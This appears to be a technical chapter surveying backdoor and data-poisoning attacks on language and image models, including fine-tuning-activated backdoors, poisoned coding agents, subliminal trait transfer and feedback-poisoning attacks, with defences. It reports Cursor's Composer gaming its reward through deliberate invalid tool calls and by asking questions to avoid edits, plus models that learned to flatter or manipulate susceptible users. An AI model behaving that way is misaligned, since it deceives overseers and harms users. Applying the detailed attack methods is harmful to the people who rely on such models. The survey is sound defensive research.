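Adapters create a new problem for a server that inspects updates. Each participant sends two matrices, B and A, but the model is changed by their product, BA. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, exploit systems that check the two matrices separately and never check the product. For example, if B is the row (1, 1), then a column A containing 1 and −1 gives a product of 0, while one containing 1 and 1 gives 2. Both versions of A have the same norm, so checking the size of each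 matrix would not reveal the difference. The attack worked on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2 and evaded standard anomaly detectors. A server that sees each participant's matrices could multiply them and check the result, but secure aggregation would prevent that.

An attacker may not need to control any participants. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues in which honest participants unknowingly trained on poisoned examples spread among them. Less than 10% of the training data was poisoned, yet the backdoor worked more than 85% of the time. Existing defences missed it because they look for malicious participants. The attacker doesn't have to break into phones, but still has to get the examples into many people's data. This is probably easier if participants download their training examples from the same public source than if they use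 their own messages. *ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes a defence in which honest participants filter their own data with help from the others, since one participant's data may not be enough to recognise the poison.

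## Open models that misbehave only after the user fine-tunes them

When a company downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on its own computers, a stranger may have made the starting weights, even though strangers can't contribute updates as they can in federated learning. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face host millions of fine-tuned models, and a careful company would test one for safety before using it. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) showed in *Watch Your Steps* that such a test can miss a planted behaviour that appears only after the company fine-tunes the model on its own harmless data.

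The user's fine-tuning triggers the misbehavior in these models, whereas an ordinary backdoor activates only when its trigger appears in the input. The attacker therefore has nothing left to do after publishing the model, and does not need to know who will download it or what data they will use.

### Planting a behaviour that is not yet visible

The researchers call their method FAB, for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors. It trains the weights θ to make the sum of three terms as small as possible:

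λ₁ · KL(θ, θ_clean) + λ₂ · A(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · A(θ + ε)

The function A is low when a model behaves as the attacker wants, for example by inserting advertisements into its answers. The λs set the weight of each term.

The KL(θ, θ_clean) term makes the model look normal at release. It measures how much the model's word probabilities differ from a clean model's, and it is the only term applied to the weights exactly as the attacker will publish them.

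A(ft(θ)) makes the model misbehave after fine-tuning. At each step, the attacker's program copies the model, briefly fine-tunes the copy on a general-purpose dataset, and measures how close the copy comes to the attacker's goal. It then adjusts the original so the next copy comes closer.

The attacker cannot know how the user will train the model. To make the attack tolerate that variation, the program also adds random noise ε to the weights θ and uses the term A(θ + ε) to train the model to misbehave in that state too.

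Suppose a model had only one weight, which the attacker publishes at 1.00. The KL term makes the model behave well between 0.98 and 1.02, and the other two terms make it misbehave outside that range. If fine-tuning moves the weight to 1.05 or 0.93, the user gets the planted behaviour, whatever the training data were about. In a real model, the direction of the change also matters, and a large enough change can erase the planted behaviour.

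Calculating exactly how the original model should change would require tracing the effect of every weight through the whole simulated run. The researchers instead compute the gradient for the fine-tuned copy and apply it to the original, as if the simulated run had added a fixed amount to each weight. Even so, every step of the attack includes a complete short training run, so it takes much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning.

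### Advertisements after training on maths

In the first test, the planted behaviour was to mention "McDonald" in answers to ordinary questions. The researchers attacked two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned each on four public datasets in turn and asked it 1,500 questions. The table shows the share of answers that contained the name.

| Data the user trained on | Phi-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
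|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General questions and answers (AlpacaGPT4) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Programming (CodeAlpaca) | 47.2% | 11.3% |
| Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | 43.8% | 48.3% |
| Maths (OpenMathInstruct) | 65.3% | 27.5% |

Clean versions of the two models never exceeded 0.1%, so the advertisements did not come from the datasets. A user who fine-tuned Phi-2 on maths and then tested it only on maths might not notice them.

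The attack failed completely when the user fine-tuned on AlpacaGPT4. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that this dataset directly opposes the planted behaviour because it answers everyday questions without advertising. Another possible explanation is that the attacker's simulated runs used Alpaca, a closely related dataset. In a separate test, the attack was always weakest when the user trained on the dataset the attacker had simulated. The researchers' explanation is more likely, because AlpacaGPT4 did activate a different planted behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, which its examples do little to oppose.

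A third planted behaviour, refusing ordinary requests with a plausible excuse, was harder to activate because most fine-tuning data train a model to answer. After fine-tuning on maths, the attacked Llama model refused 25.2% of ordinary questions, compared with 3.1% for the clean model. After fine-tuning on programming, the attacked model refused fewer than 1%.

The researchers also combined fine-tuning with a conventional trigger, so that Llama-3.2-1B advertised only if the user had fine-tuned it and the question contained a certain keyword. With the keyword, the advertised name appeared in 40% to 68% of answers, depending on the data. Without the keyword, it appeared in at most 0.4%, so a user who tested the fine-tuned model on ordinary questions would still see almost no advertising.

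### Safety training can weaken without an attacker

The most dangerous behaviour in the study was answering harmful requests. The researchers started from two versions of Llama-3.2 that Meta had trained to refuse such requests, and measured how often each complied.

| Data the user trained on | Ordinary 3B model | Attacked 3B model | Ordinary 1B model | Attacked 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
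| General questions and answers | 11.0% | 55.5% | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| Programming | 42.7% | 89.9% | 32.6% | 82.8% |
| Medical research questions | 22.5% | 92.1% | 8.8% | 73.6% |
| Maths | 24.2% | 94.7% | 19.8% | 93.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the attacked 3B model was slightly safer than the ordinary one. After fine-tuning on maths, it complied with almost every harmful request.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in a model that nobody has tampered with. Training the ordinary 3B model on programming exercises raised its compliance rate from 4.4% to 42.7%. Practically every example in such a dataset is a request followed by a helpful answer. Training therefore rewards the model for helping and never for refusing, so nothing keeps the weights that refusals depend on from changing. Image classifiers forget earlier tasks for much the same reason.

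Qi and colleagues had already reported this effect in 2024, and Li and colleagues confirmed it in their 2026 survey. Li and colleagues also tested defences that act before, during or after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one phase seldom stopped an attack from another. How well a defence worked also depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had received safety training.

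Training on harmless data does not always make a model less safe. The ordinary 1B model complied with fewer harmful requests after training on medical questions than before. The effect varies too much for a company to predict it from the subject of its data.

This natural loss of safety also makes the attack harder to recognize. A company that found its programming assistant answering most harmful requests could easily blame its own fine-tuning. To check, it could fine-tune the original developer's copy of the model on the same data and compare the two. In these tests, the official 3B model would have reached 42.7% and the attacked one 89.9%.

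### How much depends on the user's settings

Gloaguen and colleagues' own figures only partly support their description of the attack as strongly robust to the user's choices. They repeated the advertising test on Llama-3.2-1B, changing one setting at a time from a baseline close to the defaults of Hugging Face's training software.

| Change to the user's training | Medical questions | Programming | Maths |
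|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Step size starts low and rises gradually | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA adapter instead of all the weights | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Step size cut to a fifth | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Step size doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| A different update formula (Adafactor) | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Most of these changes cut the success rate by more than half, and doubling the step size almost eliminated the attack. Larger steps also removed backdoors from the image classifiers discussed earlier. The LoRA result matters most in practice, because people with limited computing power usually train adapters. However, the researchers argue that an attacker who publishes a model openly does not need every user to activate the attack. Many users presumably keep the default settings, with which the attack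 works best. The researchers did not repeat the test for harmful requests, where the effect was already much stronger and might survive more changes.

The experiments used only models of up to 3 billion parameters because the simulated training runs require a lot of computing power. It is not known whether the attack works on much larger models, though an attacker with more computing power could try.

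The attacked models also scored lower on several standard tests. The 3B model that learned to answer harmful requests fell from 68.5% to 56.4% on school maths problems and from 56.7% to 42.7% on programming, although it gained almost seven points on science questions. Anyone who compared it with Meta's original would notice the drop, but people often download a modified model because it does one thing well, which an attacker can exploit. The researchers trained a 3B model that was six percentage points better than its clean counterpart at Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain. Its answers contained advertising 1.4% of the time before fine-tuning and up to 92.3% of the time afterwards.

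Other changes to the weights can also reveal the planted behaviour. People often quantize a model, rounding its weights to a few bits each, to fit it into less memory. Rounding the attacked Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits made it advertise in 91.8% of its answers without any fine-tuning, while rounding to 8 bits had no effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%. In the one-weight example, 8-bit rounding would leave the weight between 0.98 and 1.02, and 4-bit rounding would push it outside that range.

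Gloaguen and colleagues therefore suggest running safety tests on a rounded or noisy copy of the model before fine-tuning, which takes little effort. Users may also notice the attack themselves, since anyone who downloaded the advertising model and ran it at 4 bits would see the advertisements immediately. An attacker could try to train the model to pass the noise test as well, but would then have to give up the noise term, without which the attack's success rate on medical questions fell from 40.1% to 11.9%.

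### Image models with a hidden trigger

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers for a classifier to use. The attack takes effect only after the user fine-tunes the encoder and the attacker then adds a faint pattern to a picture.

The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder and searches for a pattern that misleads all the copies but not the original. Next, the attacker trains the encoder to respond to this pattern while also teaching it the user's likely task. Finally, the attacker trains it to ignore the pattern. The user's fine-tuning undoes this last step but leaves the backdoor in place. Teaching the ordinary task proved essential, probably because the backdoor then relies on the same internal features as the task, which fine-tuning preserves.

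In one test on aerial photographs, the pattern was meant to make the model classify pictures as parking lots. It worked 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, while the fine-tuned model classified 93% of ordinary pictures correctly. In another test, the model classified tissue samples by whether they contained a tumour, using images from a hospital that was not in its training data. Adding the pattern changed the classification from "tumour" to "no tumour" for 72% of the samples that contained one. Both attack results are for ResNet-50, a common network. Attacks on CLIP, a newer kind of encoder, were usually less successful.

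The attacker has to guess the user's task well enough to collect similar pictures. When the attacker prepared an encoder for photographs of house numbers but the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the attack succeeded only 0.04% of the time.

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports an attack that needs no such guess. The attacker simulated fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and the user trained on one of five other collections, such as pets, flowers or food. The trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. These results may differ from Jin and colleagues' because the conditions were easier. All five collections contain everyday photographs, as ImageNet does, and the user trained only a LoRA adapter, which left the attacker's original weights in place. Jin and colleagues mostly let the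 user change the whole network, and did not include this attack in their comparison.

They did test seven defences against their own attack.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a working trigger | Flagged none of five encoders before fine-tuning and one of five afterwards, but suspected the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Reconstructs a trigger from the encoder | Flagged none |
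| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that ordinary pictures do not activate | After fine-tuning, cut the success rate from 87% to 20% but accuracy from 93% to 62% |
| MIMIC | Retrains the encoder to match a clean one | Cut the success rate below 4%, but more fine-tuning raised it to between 7% and 47% |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggered pictures and retrains with correct labels | Success rate of 82% after further fine-tuning |
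| DeDe | Rejects suspicious pictures | Rejected 79% to 89% of ordinary pictures |
| CLIP-Inspector | Finds and repairs backdoors in CLIP models | Flagged all five CLIP models and cut the success rate to 2%, with 95% accuracy |

Several defences seemed to work until the user trained the model again. After Fine-Pruning, for example, further training on clean pictures restored accuracy to 92% but also brought the attack's success rate back up to 48%, so a defender who tested the model straight after the repair would overestimate how well it had worked. MIMIC did best when the defender had a clean encoder to copy from, but a defender who has one could use it instead. Only CLIP-Inspector both found and removed the backdoor, and it works on just one kind of encoder.

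### Clean models and poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the user's training data instead of the model. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes the simplest way, which is to contribute poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust. Each example pairs a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action. Attackers can also poison training data through user ratings, but here they write the answers as well.

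The trigger can be the project that a piece of code belongs to, rather than an odd word that a search of the dataset would find. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* trained models to repair security flaws in code. On most projects, the models only fixed the flaw. On code from the Linux operating system, which they recognised from its file paths and coding style, they also inserted one extra line in the middle of a function, where a reader was less likely to notice it. To make the trigger precise, the training data included code from other operating systems and other projects in the same programming language as examples of where to behave normally. The extra line only wrote a message to a log, so the experiment did not test how well such a model would hide a working security hole.

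Poisoned training data are more dangerous for a coding agent, a language model connected to a program that lets it read files and run commands, than for a chat model. A programmer may review code that a chat model suggests, but an agent can act before anyone looks. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft's Defender security research group and its AI Red Team, warn that this can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. They consider both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, so a developer who checks only one is still exposed to attacks through the other.

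*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a coding agent delete all the files it is working on and end the task. The researchers first train the model on about 15,000 ordinary programming tasks, then use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts longer tasks and learns from the results. They test it in Claude Code, Codex and the open-source Pi, which are programs that run agents by supplying a model with tools and instructions. A poisoned model can misbehave inside such a program even if the program itself is genuine. To measure how well the backdoor is hidden, the researchers compare the poisoned model's scores on two programming benchmarks with those of a clean version.

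Attackers may be able to plant a backdoor even earlier, in a model's pretraining data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks, including one that leads to remote code execution. A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller, so an attacker can poison the same share of it with far less material.

Scanning the finished model can reveal some backdoors. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*, a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models that responded to a trigger with a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the usual trigger as a phrase. A trigger such as the general style of the Linux code may be harder to reconstruct,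 because no single phrase sets it off. The user would also have to scan the model after fine-tuning, because a clean model has no backdoor before then.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The poisoned examples described so far contain the bad behaviour, so a careful reader could in principle find it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than a list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

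The researchers repeated the test with a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. A copy trained on the remaining numbers still gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from normal models.

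The effect depends on the two models sharing a base, which means that they started from the same weights or very similar ones. A model with two weights shows why. Suppose its output on number lists equals the first weight plus a fifth of the second, and the second also controls how much it likes owls. The student starts at (0, 0), and the teacher, which began at the same point, has moved to (1, 3). On number lists, the teacher's output is therefore 1.6 higher than the student's. With a step size of 0.1, one training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

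0.1 × 1.6 × (1, 0.2) = (0.16, 0.032)

The student's preference for owls is now slightly stronger, although it trained only on numbers. More generally, if the teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small change d, and J describes how the weights affect the output, the first step changes the student's weights by η JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is η|Jd|², which is never negative, so a small step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. In a model with a different base, the second weight might be unrelated to owls, and training on the same numbers would have a different effect. In the experiments, traits did not pass reliably between unrelated models.

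An attacker can easily use the same base model as the victim if that model is a popular open one, because anyone can download the weights. Getting enough data into the victim's training is harder. In these experiments, the student trained entirely on the teacher's output, whereas someone who contributes to an open dataset usually supplies only a small part of it. A developer who fine-tunes on text written by another model can reduce the risk by using text from a model with a different base, but this requires a reliable record of which model wrote the text.

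## Assistants retrained on their users' feedback

An assistant that learns from its users lets anyone with an account supply some of its training data, whereas a company that fine-tunes an open model can choose its own. Spammers took advantage of a similar reliance on user feedback in Gmail's spam filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. Manipulating an assistant could do more harm than manipulating a filter that only sorts messages, because other people rely on the text and code an assistant writes.

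### Cursor's training loops

Tab, one of the language models built into the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 company blog post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a lot of data on which suggestions people want.

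Cursor's other main model, Composer, is a coding agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for it:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, for example whether they keep its edits.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards, which are numbers that rate each action.
3. A training program adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely.
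4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users and the loop starts again.

One retraining cycle uses billions of tokens from real sessions and takes about five hours. For Tab, deploying a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. According to the Tab post, most other providers release a new model only every few months.

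Cursor hurries because it trains its model with a policy gradient method. The model's choices are partly random, and training makes those that received high rewards more likely and those that received low rewards less likely. The update formula holds only for choices made by the version being updated, so the company needs new responses once the weights have changed.

Training on users' feedback has improved Cursor's models. The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted the ones it made 28% more often. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5, which is based on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.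 Cursor therefore depends on Moonshot for its starting weights and on its users for feedback.

### Reward hacking without an attacker

A model trained on rewards learns whatever raises them, including behaviour its developers did not want. This is known as reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so failures in those examples never counted against Composer. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad outcomes.

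In the other case, which was harder to see, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it did not write could not lower its score. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward did not limit how often Composer did it, and the share of requests that led to an edit kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

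Researchers at Meta trained a Llama model for the company's chatbot, Meta AI, partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can put on an answer (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They trained a second model on a million past answers to predict which ones would get a heart, then rewarded the chat model for answers with a high prediction. In a live comparison, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. But when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

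Cursor's researchers think that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. People trying to get work done object when the model fails them, which alerts the developers to the problem, while a simulated benchmark just records a higher score. This argument is reasonable if the users are honest, but a user who wants the model to behave badly will reward it for doing so.

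### How many hostile accounts it would take

The Tab post explains its reward with a simplified example, which is enough for a rough estimate of what an attack would cost. (The real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of where in the code it leads next.) An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

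0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns more by showing the suggestion than by staying silent whenever p is above 25%.

Suppose that only 10% of honest users accept a certain suggestion, perhaps because it adds an unfamiliar package to their project. Showing it earns −0.15 on average, so the model learns not to. If hostile accounts then start to accept it every time, and supply a share s of all responses in that context, the overall acceptance rate becomes

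p = 0.1(1 − s) + s = 0.1 + 0.9s

This exceeds 25% once s is more than one sixth. The share depends on how many honest users the suggestion already convinces.

| Honest users who accept | Share of responses the attacker must exceed | Hostile responses needed per 1,000 honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.5% | more than 306 |
| 10% | 16.7% | more than 200 |
| 20% | 6.3% | more than 66 |

An attacker therefore needs fewer responses to promote a suggestion that looks normal but contains a subtle flaw than to promote an obviously bad one. The amount of traffic matters even more. For a popular library that gets 100,000 honest responses a day, the attacker in the middle row needs more than 20,000 a day, but for an obscure library that gets 50 a week, 11 a week are enough.

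When the attacker stops, honest users reject the suggestion again and its expected reward returns to −0.15, so the model should unlearn it. But rejections arrive slowly in contexts with few honest users, so the rare contexts that are easiest to attack are likely to be the slowest to recover.

This example is an illustration. Cursor reports no such attack, and neither of its posts discusses hostile users. A real model also does not learn about each context separately, so rejections of similar suggestions in other contexts would weaken the attack.

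An attacker might not need people to accept suggestions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's training loop. A plugin in the user's editor reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user does something else or lets ten seconds pass. Someone who alters the plugin could report acceptances that never happened, much as an attacker's phone can send a false update in federated learning.

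Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each person's feedback would then have more influence, because fewer people would supply it. If five people worked equally on one part of the code and one of them was disloyal, that employee would provide a fifth of the responses there, more than the sixth needed in the example.

Voluntary feedback gives a determined attacker a different advantage. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, according to Han and colleagues, so an account that puts a heart on every answer leaves a thousand times as many per message as the average user. The training set contained about 100,000 answers with hearts. If an attacker had supplied 1,000 of these, they would make up 1% of the total, and a much larger share on a subject that few people discuss. Hearts were especially common on recommendations, which a dishonest seller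 would most want to influence. The chat model's training reduced the effect of hearts, though, because it gave more weight to rewards for helpfulness and, in most versions, for safety.

### Rating an answer the model chose at random

An attacker who can only rate answers has to wait for the model to produce the unwanted one by itself, but a chat user can also write the prompt. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed how an attacker can use prompts and ratings together to change what a model tells everyone else, without being able to edit the model's answers or add finished examples to its training data.

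The attacker gives the model two statements, one ordinary and one false, and asks it to pick one at random and reply with only that statement. The attacker then gives the reply a thumbs-up if it is the false statement and a thumbs-down if it is the ordinary one. In the main example, the false statement describes a made-up African jungle animal called a "wag". The operator later trains the model on these ratings together with those of ordinary users.

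The random choice solves two problems for the attacker. Let p be the probability that the model gives the false statement. If p is close to 0, there is hardly ever anything to reward. If p is close to 1, the model already does what the rating asks for, and the gradient is close to zero. For a choice between two answers, the strength of the push from one upvote is proportional to 1 − p, and the upvote is possible only a fraction p of the time. The expected effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to

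p(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is about 25 times smaller.

Rewarding a random choice can affect someone who asks a plain question, because the attacker's prompt and the plain question use some of the same weights. Suppose the model's leaning towards the false statement is the sum of two weights, one that starts at −3 and is activated by the subject, and one that starts at +3 and is activated by the instruction to choose at random. A plain question activates only the first weight, so by the logistic function used earlier for the spam filter, it produces the false statement 5% of the time. The attacker's prompt activates both weights and produces the false statement 50% of the time.

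One upvote with a step size of 0.5 raises each weight by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The attacker's prompt now produces the false statement 62% of the time and the plain question 6% of the time. The upvote doesn't record that the user liked the statement only as part of a game, so training raises the weight for the subject as well as the one for the instruction. Each further upvote has less effect as the attacker's prompt produces the false statement more reliably, but about 400 upvotes would bring the first weight to 0, and a plain question would then produce the false statement half of the time.

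The attacker can strengthen the connection by adding the ordinary question to the prompt, so that it resembles what other people will ask.

### What changed in the poisoned models

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 200 poisoned examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones, using KTO, a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They offered the model a false statement and an ordinary one and measured how often it preferred the false one. The rate rose from 5% to 51% with the random-choice prompt alone, and to 65% when the prompt also contained the ordinary question. The model's scores on a short general-knowledge test remained stable.

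A model guessing between two options would score about 51%, so the weaker attack made the model about as likely to choose the false statement as the true one, but did not make it favour the false one. Choosing the false statement from a list is also much easier than recalling it unprompted. The researchers' poster for a 2026 conference workshop summarises later results that show a large difference between the two.

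| What the attacker can do and wants to plant | False statement chosen from two options | False statement in a free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add finished examples to the training data; false claims | 97% | 93% |
| Write prompts and rate answers; invented animal | 65% | 11% |
| Write prompts and rate answers; fake financial news | 87% | 8% |

The fake news included a report that the US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by 1.5 percentage points at an emergency meeting. The free answers in the lower two rows come from tests with far more training data. For false facts, the 2026 version of the paper gives a rate of 16% with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but it was low in every case.

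The top row shows that preference training can firmly plant a false fact with only 200 examples. Restricting users to prompts and ratings therefore protects a model considerably. Much of what the model learns from the attacker's strange prompts seems not to carry over to other prompts.

The restriction did much less to prevent insecure code. The attacker wanted the model to write code that disables the check that a website's security certificate is genuine, which would let an eavesdropper pose as the site. In the first version of the paper, the rate of insecure code rose from at most 3% to 53% when 40% of the examples were poisoned. The 2026 version reports insecure code in 60% of free-form answers but describes the training set as 10% poisoned, so it is unclear how much poisoned data the attack needs. Code may be an easier target because the attack changes only one setting in an otherwise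 normal answer. The prompt also looks more like a real request than one that asks the model to choose between two statements about an imaginary animal.

The 2026 abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* describes an attack that "a single unprivileged user" could carry out. This is correct in that the attack needs no special access, but in the main experiment the attacker supplied a tenth of all the feedback, which no single user of a large chatbot would do. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two factual prompts, four headlines and one security flaw, and that commercial providers may already filter out such attacks. The effect was also weaker with DPO, another common training method, which learns from pairs of answers.

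The researchers tried the random-choice prompt on GPT-5, which produced the unwanted statement 43% of the time. This shows that a more capable model will follow the instruction, but they could not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so they could not test whether its answers to other users would have changed.

### Whether honest feedback dilutes the attack

A tenth of the feedback on a large chatbot would be an enormous number of ratings, so it matters whether an attacker needs a certain share of the ratings or a certain number. The poster reports that the effect depends on the absolute number of malicious ratings and that ordinary data do not cancel it. Theoretical work on DPO seems to contradict this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites an earlier proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds preference pairs must add them in proportion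 to the size of the original dataset.

Yang and colleagues themselves study an attacker who reverses existing labels, so that the rejected answer in a pair becomes the preferred one. Their model is log-linear, which means that each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, σ the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded preference, and β a constant of the method. The pair's gradient is

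β(σ − 1)v with the correct label, and βσv with the label reversed

The difference is βv. It does not depend on the model's weights, so an attacker who knows the features can calculate the effect of every reversal before training starts. The features are scaled so that no v is longer than 2, and no single reversal can therefore shift the total gradient by more than 2β. If the honest data pull away from the attacker's target weights with a total gradient of length G, the attacker has to reverse at least

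G / (2β)

labels. With β = 0.1 and G = 40, that is 200. If the operator collects twice as much of the same kind of honest data, G rises to 80 and the minimum to 400, so the attack does become more expensive in proportion.

But if all the additional data concern other subjects, on which the attacker wants no change and which depend on separate features, the attacker's target already fits those data and they add nothing to G. This may explain the apparent conflict. Honest users give no feedback on wags, so a million ratings on other subjects would barely oppose the attacker. But many of those ratings would be on ordinary requests for code, and at least some of them would favour the secure version. As in the Cursor example, an attacker mainly has to outweigh the people who give feedback on the same subject.

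Real language models use many of the same weights for different subjects, so feedback on unrelated subjects could still help or hurt the attacker. The theory for log-linear models cannot predict the size of this effect.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, feedback from ordinary users helped to make GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, worse without any attacker being involved. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on 25 April, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

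OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The feedback may therefore have been only part of the cause. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

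The update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the offline tests and the user trial, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was quick because the fault affected conversations on every subject and because the company still had the old weights. An attack that changed only the model's answers about one small company's product might go unnoticed for months.

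Feedback can also produce harmful behaviour that only some users see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate the most susceptible users while behaving normally with the rest, and the researchers warn that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity may miss this. The behaviour resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of person, although nobody planted it.

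### Filtering the feedback

The simplest defence is to remove bad ratings before training, but Meta had little success with it. Its prediction model gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that caused this with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They decided to leave hostile examples in the data and rely on a separate safety reward to counteract them. That reward penalises harmful answers, so it would probably not penalise a false but polite recommendation.

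The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* are easier to recognise, because the attacker has to write out the statement the model should repeat. An operator could ignore ratings on any answer that largely copies the user's prompt. *LLM Hypnosis* varied the wording of its prompts, but this rule would not depend on the wording. It would also discard some honest ratings, for example on proofreading, where the answer is supposed to resemble the prompt. It would be less effective against the attack on code, because the prompt there contains only the name of one setting and the model writes the rest.

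Developers can also use a second language model to filter out bad training examples. Williams and colleagues found that this helped in some of their tests but backfired in others, where the trained model learned forms of manipulation that were harder to detect.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a newer method, Trim-K, that does not try to identify the attacker's examples. Reversing a pair's label shifts the gradient by βv. The length of that shift is the same whichever label is correct, so the operator can calculate it for every pair, even if the dataset is already poisoned. If the operator believes the attacker has reversed at most K labels, Trim-K removes the K pairs whose reversal would shift the gradient most. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

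Trim-K removes the pairs whose two answers differ most, and these may well be among the most informative. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting gradient can be from the one that complete, honest data would give. However, the limit does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. In a dataset of N pairs, K reversals can move the ordinary average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest shifts divided by N, and the simplest form of the limit for Trim-K is that amount plus two further terms. Yang and colleagues do not claim that their theorem ranks the methods, and in their experiments trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the pairs with the largest shifts.

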